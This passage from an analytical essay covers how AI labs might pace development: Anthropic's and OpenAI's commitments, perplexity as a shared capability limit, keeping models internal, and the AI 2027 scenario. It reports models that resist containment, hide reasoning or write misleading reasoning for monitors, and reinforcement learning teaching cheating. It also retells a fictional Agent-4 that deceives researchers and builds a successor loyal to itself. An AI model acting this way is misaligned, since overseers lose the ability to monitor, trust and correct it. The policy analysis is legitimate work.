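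The new promise may seldom require anything of Anthropic. The company itself judges whether it has a significant lead, and American labs overtake each other so often that none holds one for long. Anthropic's defenders can reply that stopping while a less careful lab takes the lead would not make anyone safer, and that admitting this in advance is more honest. That is a reasonable argument against a long pause by one lab, but a weaker one against a short pause, since OpenAI stopped for two weeks and still released a leading model soon afterwards.

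Anthropic has since stated its intentions more strongly. In November a spokesperson told Mills that the company "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. However, outsiders can hold a lab only to its policy, even if the lab can do more than the policy requires.

### Agreed limits and how to measure them

In September OpenAI said it would advocate international standards for "when and how development should slow or stop". In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that labs adopt common capability limits, with each lab passing a limit only once it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Because each lab would adopt the limits on its own, the plan carries less antitrust risk than a signed agreement.

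Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, made a broader version of the proposal on November 30. They wanted to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to raise the limits as safeguards improved and people became more capable. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify the threshold or how to pass, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). If labs kept to such limits, they would restore across several companies the link between capabilities and safeguards that Anthropic had loosened for itself.

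Pachocki uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gave every correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

OpenAI published its own figures, even though they help competitors see where it stands. They also show the measure's main weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have done little to slow the company before late 2025.

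In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on pretraining would slow AI. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models did overall. If the same is true of the leading labs, six months under a fixed limit would delay AI by about three months. Ivanov's confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent implies a delay of one and a half to four months. Labs might also put more effort into the later stages of training once they could not improve pretraining, which would shorten the delay.

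Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also warned that limiting loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. That could weaken the limit, and it could also make AI more dangerous, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat when cheating earns a higher score.

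Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had proposed three other measures in September: how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power. These relate more directly to the danger that worries both companies, an AI that improves itself without human control. But they are probably harder to compare between labs, since one company could count a piece of research as mostly human and another could count the same work as mostly automated. Perplexity scores have a similar problem because they depend on the test text and on how a model splits text into pieces, but outside evaluators could run the same test on every model.

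OpenAI and Anthropic now agree that labs need common measures for pacing. Each has published figures that labs usually keep secret, but neither has named a figure at which it would stop.

### Models that stay inside the lab

A lab could also respond to the danger by never releasing its strongest models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills that OpenAI and Anthropic have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees doubt the companies can release them safely. The sources said some models are difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees want the companies to use future models only internally, while others think the companies should stop training new ones.

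Labs would delay the next capability if they stopped training, but if they kept training and only stopped releasing models, it would arrive on the same date or sooner. A lab that doubled its research computing by withdrawing products from customers might do research about 1.4 times as fast, based on Parrack's estimate of how much computing power speeds up research. It would also lose the income that pays for the next data centre, so the gain might not last. Labs might avoid that loss by selling the model's results instead of the model, for example to companies that need scientific or mathematical work.

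If labs kept models internal, criminals could not misuse them, and Chinese labs could not copy them by distillation without first getting access. But outsiders would lose much of their ability to see how fast AI was improving. Customers could not report failures, public leaderboards would leave out the strongest models, and officials might think they had years to prepare for a capability that already existed.

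OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility starts in training. Anthropic's answer fits the evidence better, since a rule against public release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's answer, as Mills reports it, concerns only the release date, though the company had also changed how it trains models.

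Pressure from Washington could make the problem worse, because a lab that feared a ban could keep a model secret and use it to build the next one. Evaluators embedded in the lab would help, because they could examine unreleased models.

### The two endings of AI 2027

The best-known attempt to compare racing with slowing down is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. A fictional American lab, OpenBrain, automates coding in March 2027 and keeps its best models for its own research. By autumn its newest model, Agent-4, makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. Researchers then find signs that Agent-4 is deceiving them, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese lab is two months behind.

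In the race ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 because it fears losing to China. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to itself, and by 2030 AI systems have killed nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee brings in outside researchers, who catch Agent-4 lying. The lab shuts it down and builds safer models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, although a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

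OpenBrain still builds superintelligence in the slowdown ending, only months later than in the race ending. The delay saves people because the lab uses it to get safeguards ready first. Three assumptions account for most of the difference between the endings.

When AI research becomes so fast that a lab makes a year's progress every week, a lab that pauses for eleven days gives up more than 18 months of progress at the old rate, compared with about 6 per cent of growth at METR's current rate. A short pause late in the process would therefore let researchers examine far greater changes than the same pause would today, but it would also give a rival more to gain.

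The second assumption is that researchers can solve the safety problem in a few months once they have time. The slowdown ending depends on models that reason in readable text. Mills's sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce that risk, according to Fortune (2026). If labs can no longer read their models' reasoning, a pause of the same length would achieve much less.

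In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, the US government pools the computing power of other American labs under the fictional lab OpenBrain, so that it can slow down without losing to China. The Trump administration has not attempted anything like this. It has mostly wanted the labs to compete, and without a similar intervention, a careful lab would lose some of its lead by slowing down.

Forecasts for the scenario's events have moved both later and earlier. The authors checked their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they expected. At that pace, OpenBrain would automate coding around March 2028, a year later than in the story. In December 2025 they published a new model that put automated coding several years later than their previous one, mainly because they now expected partly automated research to speed up progress less. In spring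 2026 they moved their own forecasts about a year and a half earlier.

Small differences in assumptions can produce changes that large. One version of the original forecast assumed that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. Starting from 129 days, the horizon would then grow without limit within 1,290 days, or about three and a half years. If every doubling took 129 days, the horizon would grow about a thousandfold over the same period. METR's data on the newest models are too sparse to show which assumption is more accurate.

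By December 2026 some of the scenario had come true. OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, and OpenAI had said in September that it had built an "automated research intern". The scenario's date for fully automated coding was still three months away. The scenario was less accurate about how the public would learn of the danger. In it, someone leaks a memo, whereas in 2026 OpenAI disclosed its own incidents and the heads of rival labs publicly called for a slowdown.
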